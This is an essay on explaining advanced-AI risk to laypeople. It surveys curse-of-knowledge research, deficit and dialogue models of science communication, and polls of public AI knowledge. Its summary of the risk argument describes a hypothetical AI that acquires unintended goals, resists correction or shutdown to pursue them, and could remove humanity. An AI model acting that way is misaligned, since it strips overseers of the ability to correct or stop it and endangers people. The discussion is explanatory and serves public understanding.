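# Explaining the risks of advanced AI to non-experts: why specialists misjudge what people know, and what popular books do about it

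## What has to be explained, and to whom

Explaining the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to non-experts is a kind of science communication, made harder because the experts disagree about whether the main risk exists. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites estimates of the chance of a catastrophe that range from 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to practically zero, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's systems. Specialists, the people who work on these risks, have addressed the public for more than a decade in open statements, briefings for legislators and popular books, from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They often misjudge what their readers already know, an error psychologists call the curse of knowledge.

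*Superintelligence* means an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built one. The word is stronger than *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a loose name for a system with a wide range of human-level abilities. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that they avoid "AGI" because people disagree so much about its meaning.

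*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Some definitions, such as the one in Field's glossary, require AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests. That is more demanding, since makers can intend bad things. *Existential risk* from AI covers human extinction and any permanent, severe loss of human control over the future, so it would include a world in which people survived but were permanently powerless.

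### The argument in five steps

One of the plainest versions of the argument, and one of the gloomiest, is MIRI's *The Problem*, an online introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Reduced to its main line, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Companies aim to build AI systems more capable than people.
2. Developers train such systems; they do not program them line by line.
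3. Training does not guarantee that a system ends up with the goals its developers intended.
4. A capable system with other goals could resist correction.
5. The result could be catastrophic.

The lines are short because specialists leave out what they take for granted.

The companies' aim is the easiest part to document. MIRI writes that their stated goal is AI general enough to do anything a human can do, and Kraus adds that some executives are openly planning for superintelligence. To find this plausible, a listener must already accept that machines can surpass human ability. Specialists base that belief on cases like AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch and could outplay any human within three days. Sceptics reply that the companies may fail. In Field's survey of 111 people with machine-learning experience, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth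 worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Field published in February 2025, and AI has changed a good deal since, so the same people might answer differently today.

Ordinary software is text that somebody wrote, so a programmer who finds a fault can change the faulty line. Kraus explains that engineers make a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, by arranging billions of numbers into repetitive mathematical structures and then running a fairly simple optimisation algorithm for months. The algorithm processes trillions of words and keeps adjusting the numbers. The final numbers, or *weights*, determine the model's behaviour, but nobody can look at 500 billion of them and work out how the model will behave.

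Specialists assume a lot here when they assume that the listener no longer pictures AI as code written by people. When Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of the field, told the American TV programme *60 Minutes* that nobody really knows what goes on inside these systems, his interviewer protested that people had designed them. Hinton answered that people had designed only the learning algorithm. In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the research group AI Impacts records the sceptical reply that people have long used and improved biological products without understanding how they work, so ignorance of the mechanism is nothing new.

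An opaque system may have the wrong goals because developers can score what it does but cannot measure what it is aiming at. MIRI argues that a system can give the approved answers on an ethics test without having human values. It distinguishes *outer alignment*, choosing the right goal to train for, from *inner alignment*, getting any chosen goal into the system at all, and regards inner alignment as the more fundamental problem. Having a goal in this sense does not require feelings. The chess program Stockfish has one because it steers towards a win whatever its opponent does. Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely too heavily on a comparison with natural selection, since engineers, unlike evolution, can pause the process, run tests and make changes.

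Suppose a system does acquire a goal that its makers did not intend. Switching it off or retraining it would make that goal less likely to be achieved, so a system that plans well enough would treat both as obstacles. This is one case of *instrumental convergence*, the specialists' term for the way very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The unspoken premise is that this takes only competent planning, not a survival instinct or a fear of death. The usual reply is that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 35% of Field's respondents agreed with that statement.

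Resistance alone might only be a nuisance. To explain why it could end in extinction, MIRI argues that a superintelligence would have reasons to remove people even if it didn't hate them, because they depend on air, water, food and energy that it could put to other uses, and because they could threaten it by building a rival. The listener has to accept a large assumption about power, that better thinking leads to better technology and better technology to control of the physical world. AI Impacts collects doubts about this assumption, including that powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them.

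The argument needs all five steps, so a sceptic can reject it by refuting any one of them. Kraus thinks the book leaves several of them unproven, but still grants that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Not all specialists base their concern on this argument. One of the ten arguments on the AI Impacts list is that AI could speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and put them in more people's hands, which doesn't require the AI to have wayward goals. Some of Field's respondents thought talk of rogue machines was a distraction from unethical corporations, or from slow damage to society through fake news and inequality.

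Listeners also tend to picture current AI systems when they hear these warnings. In a written statement to US senators in 2023, Malo Bourgon of MIRI said that the AI systems of the day posed no existential threat, and warned instead about smarter successors. One of Field's respondents said the biggest misconception was that the warnings are only about language models.

### Why specialists address the public

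Their best-known appeal is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to place that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war.

The signatures drew as much attention as the statement itself. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists in the world according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), both signed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who headed three leading AI companies, also signed, but no leader of Meta did. Other signatories included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and, from outside the field, Bill Gates, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the US congressman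 Ted Lieu.

In a short preamble, the organisers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement was meant to open up discussion and create common knowledge of how many experts shared the concern. Common knowledge exists when people know something and also know that the others know it, so a worried professor can speak without expecting to seem unreasonable. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the release, the organisers said they hoped to bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions considered respectable in politics.

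Specialists also have a more practical reason to explain the risks to non-experts. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the press release that reducing the risk would take global action, and MIRI wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. No laboratory can achieve either alone. Specialists who want governments to act have to persuade them, and in a democracy that means persuading some voters.

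Journalists were suspicious at once. The Los Angeles Times used the rest of its headline for *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) to ask whether the warning was a marketing ploy. That is a reasonable question about chief executives, since calling their product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. But marketing is a rather poor explanation for why professors of climate science and pandemics were on the list.

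But the statement explains almost nothing. It gives a conclusion and the names of people who accept it, but none of the five steps that would show a reader how a computer program could kill everyone. Lieu signed it, but the following year he told POLITICO that although people should perhaps be scared of the most advanced models, fear was not enough to legislate on. He said somebody would first have to tell him which danger a law was meant to prevent (a forum post, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, quotes his remarks).

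### Three audiences

Most of the popular books are meant for the general public, readers with no training in AI and no earlier exposure to the arguments. These readers can stop at any page, and they have nobody to ask when a step makes no sense. A writer has to supply every missing assumption, starting with the difference between training a system and programming it.

Policymakers are mostly laypeople too, but they have decisions to make and very little time. García Martínez, a policy advisor at the campaign group ControlAI, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 and described the experience in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. In the forum version of the report, she estimated that 80–85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. This is a campaigner's impression of those who agreed to meet her, not a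 survey result, though she met many of them.

Legislators also bring worries of their own, so the term "AI risk" does not tell them which risk a specialist means. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an American congressional roundtable in April 2026. One member feared that federal workers were entering sensitive data into chatbots, another asked about pornographic images of real people, and a third worried that a model's moral constraints might stop American forces from using lethal force.

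Specialists most easily misjudge machine-learning researchers, who know how the systems work but may never have encountered the arguments about danger. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents, and 70% of the academics among them, had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. For alignment, 33% of all respondents were that unfamiliar, and for machine-learning algorithms, none were. Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, so the true gap in knowledge could be wider.

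However, vocabulary is an imperfect test of understanding. About 51% of the same respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, so some of them evidently knew the idea but not the term. These readers also want different material. Drawing on about 100 interviews that Vael Gates conducted in 2022, Field reports that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material, usually by other machine-learning researchers, to philosophical material.

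### One-way and two-way communication

Field noticed that the respondents who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned, and suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated is weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, with people who are already worried choosing to read the literature. Field also had each respondent read one of four short passages, three on the dangers of technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and he found no statistically significant difference between the passages, but only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so he could easily have missed a modest effect.

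Scholars of science communication would recognise the suggestion as the *deficit model*, the assumption that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks information. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, separates two ideas inside it. One is that knowledge flows from people who have it to people who lack it and have nothing to contribute. The other is that people who learn more will come to agree with the experts. She traces the name to a draft that the sociologist Brian Wynne wrote for a 1988 workshop as a criticism of the conventional approach. She also looked for the evidence on which he and his allies had originally attributed this view to scientists, but could not find it.

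Later researchers did find scientists who think this way. *Dissemination or participation?* reports that the deficit view still predominates among scientists in the Netherlands. The belief that information produces agreement has less support. *Mapping mental models of science communication*, a study of academics in three German-speaking countries, cites findings that knowledge of a scientific issue may have no effect on public opinion, or may even polarise it. But Nerlich mentions a 1989 survey overview that tentatively found better-informed people more favourable to science. Neither result gives much reason to expect that a reader who follows all five steps will accept the fifth.

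The main rival is the *dialogue model*, which holds that experts should listen as well as explain, because the public has relevant information and experience. Listening can change what experts do. In *Professional Perspectives on Community and Public Engagement with Fusion Energy* (2026), an interview study, one participant recalled a research project changing direction after a member of the public asked a question. Even so, most of the methods these professionals described were one-way communication, and they often brought up how little the public knows.

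Trench, in *Towards an Analytical Framework of Science Communication Models*, doubts that scientists have made the wholesale move from deficit to dialogue that they congratulate themselves on. He points out that in Ireland, a report that influenced government spending on research recommended a "national conversation on biotechnology" while protests against genetically modified crops were running high, but the recommendation faded once the protests died down. He also notes that some advocates of dialogue want it as a more effective way to reach goals they have already chosen. A campaigner on AI risk who interviewed readers only to find out which sentence persuades them would be doing the same.

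A book is one-way communication, though its author can have conversations before writing it. Peters points out in *Beyond the deficit model* that most public communication of science is still one-way, and he objects to colleagues who denounce all of it as an example of the deficit model. Nerlich also defends simply supplying facts. She quotes a 1985 Royal Society report, which later critics treated as a classic example of deficit thinking, on why the public should understand science better. According to the report, better understanding would improve public decisions, "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made", but because people who understand an issue tend to decide better than people who do not.

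## Why people who know a subject misjudge what others know

Supplying facts helps only when the reader lacks them, and a writer usually has to guess which facts are missing. People who know a subject well guess badly, mostly by overestimating what others know about it. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber gave this error its usual name, the curse of knowledge, in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), and they credit Robin Hogarth with suggesting the term.

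The psychologist Steven Pinker calls the curse of knowledge "the single best explanation of why good people write bad prose". In a story quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, he describes an eminent biologist who gave a large general audience at a technology conference a jargon-filled talk suited to other molecular biologists. Everyone except the biologist could tell that the audience didn't understand a word. When the host stopped him and asked for a clearer version, he seemed surprised and rather annoyed.

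The biologist apparently made no allowance for his audience. Experts probably more often make some allowance but too little, which is the joke in "Average Familiarity", an instalment of Randall Munroe's web comic *xkcd*. Two geochemists remind each other that their subject is second nature to them and that ordinary people know much less about it. They then agree that the average person probably knows only the formulas for quartz, olivine and one or two feldspars.

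### Starting from oneself

Raymond Nickerson's 1999 review of the psychological research, *How We Know—and Sometimes Misjudge—What Others Know*, gives the standard account of what the geochemists are doing. People estimate what somebody else knows by starting with what they know themselves. They then take away whatever they recognise as unusual about themselves, such as a degree or a job, and what remains is their picture of a typical stranger. If they learn something about the particular person, say that she is a nurse or that she has just looked puzzled, they adjust the picture again.

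When judging what others know, it is sensible to start from what you know yourself. This takes no effort, and most of what any adult knows, such as what a bridge is for or how to use a door, is known by other adults too. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, likewise point out that one's own experience is often a good guide to what other people know.

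People estimate what others know by starting from their own knowledge and subtracting the unusual parts. They have trouble noticing which parts are unusual because they rarely remember when or where they learned a word. A specialist who has used "alignment" every day for five years, among colleagues who use it too, gets few reminders that it once needed explaining. Subtracting also takes effort, while their own knowledge comes to mind at once. People tend to stop adjusting when they reach an estimate that looks reasonable, and one just below their own level looks reasonable even though it is still much too high.

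Some psychologists put more weight on a different mechanism, *fluency misattribution*. An answer that comes to mind quickly feels easy, and people take that feeling as a sign that the question is easy for everybody. On this account, experts overestimate what others know because a term seems easy to them, not because they reason from "I know this" to "they know this".

### Steps that practice hides

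Both mechanisms concern whether the reader knows a particular thing, but an explanation can also fail because the writer no longer notices that there is something to explain. With practice, people come to perform several small steps as one, so an expert explaining a line of reasoning will leave out steps without meaning to.

Mitchell Nathan and Kenneth Koedinger, who study how people learn mathematics, call this the *expert blind spot*. In *An Investigation of Teachers' Beliefs of Students' Algebra Development* (2000), they asked teachers to rank types of problem by how hard students would find them. In one problem, a waiter multiplies his hourly wage by the six hours he worked, adds $66 in tips and gets $81.90, and the student has to find the wage. The same problem can be written as the equation *x* × 6 + 66 = 81.90.

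Many teachers expected the equation to be easier than the story problem because they assumed a student would have to translate the story into an equation before solving it, as someone fluent in algebra would. But a student with shaky algebra can take the tips off the total, which leaves $15.90, and divide by six to get $2.65, without writing an equation. The students Koedinger and Nathan tested solved about two-thirds of the story problems and fewer than half of the equations. High-school teachers, who had the most mathematical training and no longer noticed that reading an equation takes skill, were more likely than middle-school teachers to get the order of difficulty wrong.

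Pamela Hinds found a similar pattern with a more everyday skill in *The Curse of Expertise* (1999). She asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long a beginner would take to learn to use voicemail on a mobile phone. Experts guessed less than 13 minutes, but beginners took about 32. People with moderate experience came closer than the experts. OpenSesame, a company that sells workplace training, reports the result correctly, but Conversable Economist wrongly says the experts guessed about twice the true time.

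Anyone who has explained the danger of AI many times is like those algebra teachers. "It has a goal, so it will resist being switched off" feels like one step to a specialist, but a newcomer may not see the premise about planning that connects the two halves. Each omitted step adds to what some writers call inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the claim.

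### Knowing the ending

Experts differ from novices in many ways besides what they know, so comparing the two groups makes it hard to isolate the effect of knowledge. Psychologists get around this by giving a single piece of knowledge to some people and not to others.

In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff tested whether knowing how an event ended changes how likely people think that ending was. He had people read a passage about a war in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which hardly any of them could have known about, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who were not told the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. The effect did not depend on the ending being true, since readers told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha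 victory about 38%, compared with about 21% among those not told the ending.

In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the ending to answer the way other students would if they did not know it. Their answers still leaned towards the ending. A specialist rereading her own chapter has a similar problem, because she knows where the argument is going and has to judge how it will strike someone who does not.

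People are no better at remembering their own earlier ignorance. Before President Nixon's visit to China in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Several weeks after the trip, as Conversable Economist describes the study, they asked the same students to recall their predictions. Students who believed that an event had happened tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had. This *hindsight bias* undermines the obvious advice to think back to the time before you knew the subject, because your memory of that time has changed too.

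### Tapping a tune

The best-known demonstration comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral dissertation at Stanford University. She gave people a list of well-known songs and had them tap the rhythm of one on a table while a listener tried to name it. Tappers predicted that listeners would name about half of the songs. The listeners named three of 120, or 2.5%.

In the tapping experiment, the tapper hears the tune in her head and can't switch it off to hear only the knocks that the listener hears. Popular books have made the experiment famous, but it is small, and it is a fairly extreme model of explanation because tapping removes nearly all the information. Prose keeps much more of it. Still, a specialist's background knowledge acts like the tune. For example, "The system optimises for a proxy" is a complete thought only to someone who can supply the rest.

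Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly ran a test closer to ordinary speech in *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness* (2002). They gave speakers sentences with two possible meanings, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", and told them which one to convey. The gun could be Angela's weapon or something the man was carrying. Speakers tried to make the meaning clear with stress and pauses, then said whether they thought the listener had understood. When the listener had picked the wrong meaning, speakers believed they had conveyed the right one in 46% of cases. They made the opposite mistake, believing they had failed when they had succeeded, in only 12%.

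Keysar and Henly also had other people listen in who knew the intended meaning, and these eavesdroppers did not systematically overestimate how well the speakers had conveyed it. Knowledge alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the speakers did. The speakers had also tried to be clear, and they seem to have mistaken that effort for success. A colleague who knows the subject might then judge a draft slightly better than its author, even though she shares the author's vocabulary.

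The materials specialists use can also mislead them when they write for laypeople. Rainer Bromme and colleagues, who study the written advice that doctors and computer experts give to the public, describe an *illusion of evidence*. A technical diagram that the expert reads at a glance seems self-explanatory, so the expert explains it less. Even teachers, whose job is to know what their students know, can overestimate it. Tullis and Feder cite several studies in which teachers did so, across a range of ages and subjects.

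### A formula for the bias

Camerer and colleagues measured the error. They gave 51 students at the Wharton business school reports on eight real but little-known companies. The reports covered the years up to 1979, and the students had to predict each company's earnings per share for 1980. Two months later, other students received the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings added. They had to estimate the first group's average prediction, and earned money for coming within 10% of it.

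The second group had all the first group's information plus one number, so in principle they only needed to ignore that number. They should have followed what statisticians call the *law of iterated expectations*, under which a person who has all of your information and some more should be able to forecast your forecast without being influenced by the extra information.

One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, shows how the extra number affects people's judgment anyway. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. Its report mentioned, among many other things, that an acquisition had lowered the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. To people who know that earnings rose by 29 cents, this remark stands out only because it explains the rise. They can easily assume that any attentive reader would have used it, though the first group did not yet know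 there was a rise to explain. An author who rereads her own book will find many remarks like this.

The formula that Camerer and colleagues tested is

E[E(*X* | *I*₀) | *I*₁] = *w* E(*X* | *I*₁) + (1 − *w*) E(*X* | *I*₀)

Here *X* is the quantity in question, the 1980 earnings. *I*₀ is the information that the uninformed group has, and *I*₁ is the same information plus the extra knowledge. E(*X* | *I*₀) is the uninformed group's forecast, E(*X* | *I*₁) is the informed value, and the expression on the left is the informed person's estimate of what the uninformed people will say. In words:

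estimate = *w* × informed value + (1 − *w*) × uninformed value

The weight *w* measures the strength of the curse, from 0 for a person who ignores the extra knowledge completely, as the law requires, to 1 for a person who assumes that everybody has it. The students fell between the two. A separate group who had not seen the 1980 figures guessed the first group's predictions without any consistent error, so the task itself did not cause the students' error.

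The formula also carries over to vocabulary. In an invented example, 90% of specialists and 20% of readers know a certain term. A specialist with *w* = 0.5 will estimate that 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 55% of readers know it, so she concludes that most of them do and leaves it undefined. If something halves her bias, so that *w* = 0.25, her estimate falls to 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 20 = 37.5%, which is much closer to the true figure but still nearly double it. Four in five readers don't know the term, but whether she now defines it may depend on how many readers she is willing to lose.

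Newton did not calculate *w* for her tappers, but we can work it out from her results. If the informed value is 100%, because the tapper can hear the song, and the uninformed value is 2.5%, then a prediction of 50% means *w* is about 0.49.

The halving in the invented example resembles a real result. Camerer and colleagues, who were economists, suspected that a market would eliminate the error by penalizing it. So they had two groups of nine informed students trade an asset that paid out what the uninformed students had predicted on average. Anyone who let the real 1980 earnings influence their bids would misprice it. The traders showed roughly half as much bias as students at the University of Chicago who made the same estimates alone. However, the results varied a lot, and the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies.

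Camerer and colleagues think prices improved because the less biased traders had some idea that they were less biased, and so bid and traded a little more often, which moved prices in the right direction. Publishing has nothing quite like this, because an author decides how much knowledge to assume and readers who know less have no similar way to correct her. Camerer and colleagues also note that the curse of knowledge can do some good in a market, since a seller who assumes that buyers can see a product's fault will ask less for it. A confused reader probably gets no similar compensation.

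### How large the effect is

Newton's figures suggest an enormous bias, but later work gives good reason to expect a smaller one. The clearest case is *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007), which adapted for adults a test that psychologists normally give to small children. In the story, a girl puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all the containers. Participants judged where the girl would look first when she came back. She can't know about the move, so knowing the violin's new place should not affect their answers. But participants who knew that it was now in a red container, which stood where the blue one had been, gave an average probability of 34% that the girl would look there first, against 23% among participants who knew only that it had moved.

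Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated Birch and Bloom's test in seven experiments with large samples. The combined evidence showed an effect in the same direction, but they estimated its size at less than half of what Birch and Bloom had reported. They also calculated that the original study had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that small. When a small study detects an effect despite such low odds, chance has usually inflated the result, so the later estimate deserves more trust.

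Hindsight bias has held up better. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant, Brockway and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call small to moderate.

The trivia experiments by Tullis and Feder allow a more direct comparison. In them, 131 students answered 40 general-knowledge questions three times and saw the correct answer each time. After each question, the students estimated what percentage of people would know the answer without having studied it. An earlier group of 100 students had supplied the true percentages. By the third round, the participants' own scores had risen from 43% to 88%, and their overestimate of other people's knowledge had risen from 9 percentage points to 12.

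The bias was present from the first round and grew, but three points is not much when the students' own scores had doubled. The students had an advantage over real experts, though, because they had learned the answers in a laboratory within the hour and knew exactly what they had learned there. Tullis and Feder suspect that the bias would be stronger if people had time to forget where they had learned something, and specialists have usually had years to forget.

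Besides average overestimation, the researchers measured how well the students could tell easy questions from hard ones, by correlating each student's estimates with the true percentages. This correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.49 over the three rounds. For a writer, this error may matter more. Someone who overestimates everything by the same amount still knows which terms most need a definition, while someone who has lost track of the order will explain the easy ones and skip the hard ones. Students did rank the questions better when they saw the answers than when they never saw them, because an obscure answer hints that a question is hard, but further repetition made their rankings worse.

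These experiments may not all concern the same error. *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning From Preschool to Old Age* (2021) reports that hindsight bias and false-belief errors both appear reliably across the lifespan, but that people prone to one are no more likely than others to be prone to the other. That would be surprising if the curse of knowledge were a single weakness. It may be safer to treat it as a family of similar-looking mistakes, in which case we can infer little about one task from a value of *w* measured on another.

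Findings also differ on whether ignorance biases people's judgments of what others know, as it should if people simply project their own state of mind. *Children Are Cursed*, an earlier study of three- to five-year-olds by Birch and Bloom, found that children misjudged others only when they themselves knew more, and that younger children did so more than older ones. Ignorance does apparently mislead adults to some extent. In one of Tullis and Feder's experiments, people who had to attempt each question first gave lower estimates of others' knowledge for questions they had never studied than people who did not have to attempt them.

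We can't estimate from this evidence how much AI specialists misjudge what the public knows. To measure that, researchers would have to ask specialists what the public knows and then ask members of the public what they know.

### What fails to help, and what might

Knowing about the curse of knowledge seems to help little. Tullis and Feder cite an experiment in which explicit warnings did not reduce the bias (Pohl and Hell, 1996) and another in which instructions to concentrate on the other person's perspective did not either (Damen and colleagues, 2020). Hinds tried asking her experts to recall their own first attempts and giving them a list of problems that beginners run into, but neither improved their predictions much.

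Financial incentives have also failed to eliminate the bias. Tullis and Feder cite a 1995 study by Kennedy in which neither rewards nor punishments reduced it in accounting decisions. Camerer and colleagues paid their students for accuracy and the bias persisted, though without an unpaid group for comparison they could not rule out that payment helped a little. Since people still get it wrong when they are trying and have money at stake, carelessness is a poor explanation for the bias, and telling specialists to try harder is unlikely to fix it.

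The evidence on whether feedback helps seems contradictory. Camerer and colleagues told 13 of the Chicago students, after each guess, what the uninformed group had predicted. These students did no better than 19 who got no feedback. The samples are small, and after hearing how far off she had been on one company, each student moved on to a different company with a different report. She could learn that she tended to err, but not what the uninformed group would predict from the next report.

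Tullis and Feder suggest that many remedies fail because getting people to rely less on their own knowledge does not make their estimates of what others know more accurate. The usual account, that people rely too heavily on their own knowledge, predicts that it should. They tested this prediction in their last experiment, with 352 participants. Everyone studied some of the answers up to three times and others not at all. Half of the participants then answered each question themselves before estimating how many others could, which brought their own knowledge to mind. The other half made all their estimates first. This second group relied less on their own knowledge but were no better at telling hard questions from easy ones (the correlations were 0.47 and 0.48).

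Tullis and Feder conclude that the participants had nothing better to rely on. A writer who sets their own knowledge aside and knows nothing about the reader can only guess. Tullis and Feder claim to explain only the failure to tell hard from easy, not the general tendency to guess too high. If they are right, warnings fail because they tell the writer to stop using one source of information without supplying another.

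On this view, information about actual readers should help, and there is some direct evidence that it does. In *Information About a Layperson's Knowledge Supports Experts in Giving Effective and Efficient Online Advice to Laypersons* (2005), Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl set up 80 pairs in which a computer expert answered a layperson's questions in writing. Some of the experts could see an assessment of how much their partner knew. These experts gave more effective explanations, and their exchanges were more efficient. They adjusted to the particular person rather than just writing more simply for everyone, which a general reminder to be clear would not have allowed them to do.

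This feedback differed from the kind that failed in Chicago because it was about the same person who would read the explanation. For a book, the nearest equivalent is to watch a few newcomers read a draft and note where they get lost. Hinds found that people with moderate experience predicted beginners' performance better than experts did, so someone who learned the subject last year may be a better first editor than someone who has taught it for twenty years.

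### The cost of underestimating a reader

If specialists reliably overestimate their readers, they could instead assume that readers know nothing and explain everything. In *Is Underestimation Less Detrimental Than Overestimation?* (2008), Jörg Wittwer, Matthias Nückles and Alexander Renkl tested whether this is the safer mistake. They again used written exchanges between computer experts and laypeople, but varied what the experts were told about their partner's knowledge. Some experts saw an accurate assessment, while others saw one that overstated or understated what the partner knew.

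Laypeople learned most when the expert had accurate information about what they already knew. Overestimating and underestimating their knowledge both reduced what they learned. People whose knowledge the expert had overestimated mostly asked follow-up questions about things they had not understood. People whose knowledge had been underestimated asked for information the explanation had left out. This is to be expected, since an expert who spends a paragraph explaining what a file is has less room for the answer.

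Too much explanation can hinder readers who already know the material. In *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (2003), Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and colleagues review experiments in which detailed guidance helped beginners but did nothing for more experienced learners, or made them do worse. They argue that experienced learners cannot easily ignore text in front of them, and use up attention matching it against what they already know. Machine-learning researchers are in this position when an introduction to AI risk begins by explaining what a neural network is. They may also stop reading before they reach the arguments, which many of them have never seen.

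In a book, though, overestimating what readers know is probably a worse mistake than underestimating it. Wittwer and his colleagues studied conversations, in which a confused layperson could write back and ask. A reader of a book can't, but she can skip a definition she doesn't need. That favours erring on the side of explaining, provided the explanations are short. A machine-learning researcher can read a clause defining "alignment" in about two seconds, but opening with three pages on how computers work would delay the argument.

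## What the public knows about advanced AI

How much a writer has to define depends on what readers already know, and "knowing about AI" can mean several things. People may have heard of AI, used it, understood how companies make it, or worried about it. These don't always go together, since someone can worry about AI without having used it, or use a chatbot every day and still believe that a programmer wrote its answers.

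### Hearing about AI and using it

Almost every American adult has now heard of AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. Asked "How much have you heard or read about artificial intelligence (AI)?", 48% answered "a lot", 48% "a little" and 3% "nothing at all". In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, 26% had answered "a lot" and 15% "nothing at all", though the question then began with a short description of AI. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in September 2025, 98% had recently seen or heard something about AI, according to the news site DC Journal.

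These numbers don't help a writer much, because "a little" could mean a single television report. Knowing what people picture is more useful. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), a chapter of the same report, lists the kinds of AI that first came to people's minds. Chatbots came first for 29%, and robots or science fiction for 8%. The 8% may seem low given how often specialists complain about *The Terminator*, but a film can shape somebody's ideas without being the first thing they mention. Fewer than one person in 200 named AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and are much closer to what specialists warn about.

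When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?", 49% said yes, and about a quarter of all adults said they used one daily. The figure was 33% in August 2024, but Pew's question that year was whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, which would include anyone who tried one once and gave up. The real increase may therefore be larger than 16 points. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, an ABC News article by Guskin and Schreier (2026), describes the 49% as people who have used chatbots before, which is what the 2024 question measured.

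Younger adults are much more likely to use chatbots. Among adults under 50, 57% use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over, and roughly three-quarters of people aged 65 or older never use any chatbot. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% of non-users, while not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason for 29%.

Specialists' beliefs about what the public knows can be out of date as well as wrong. In September 2025 Scott Alexander, a blogger who has also helped to choose which AI safety groups receive grants, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He called the general public "information-starved" and told his readers that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT and 20% had never heard of it, evidently expecting them to be surprised. His figures match a Pew survey from about six months earlier. By February 2026, most Americans (55%) still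 said they did not use ChatGPT, and 13% had heard nothing about chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. The gap he described has clearly narrowed, although these questions differ slightly from the ones behind his figures.

### Understanding how it works

Using a chatbot doesn't teach people much about what it is doing. The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked people in a survey what happens when someone asks a tool like ChatGPT a question. Mishra (2026) reports in *How do people think AI works?* that only 28% chose the correct answer, that the system guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a prewritten script.

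The popular wrong answer is understandable, because many people encounter AI inside a search engine and some chatbots do search the web before they reply. In Pew's survey, 60% of Americans said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. But two-thirds of respondents chose one of the two wrong answers, and both imply that the text existed before anyone asked for it. If that were true, the company could remove a harmful reply by deleting it from a file.

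Specialists mean something different when they say that developers train AI systems and don't program them. On a related question in the same survey, older people tended to answer that programmers had written rules, while the youngest adults were the most likely to answer correctly. College graduates and frequent users also did better than others. A writer who starts with the difficulty of giving a trained system the right goals therefore skips at least one step that most readers need explained, including many who use chatbots at work.

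### What people worry about

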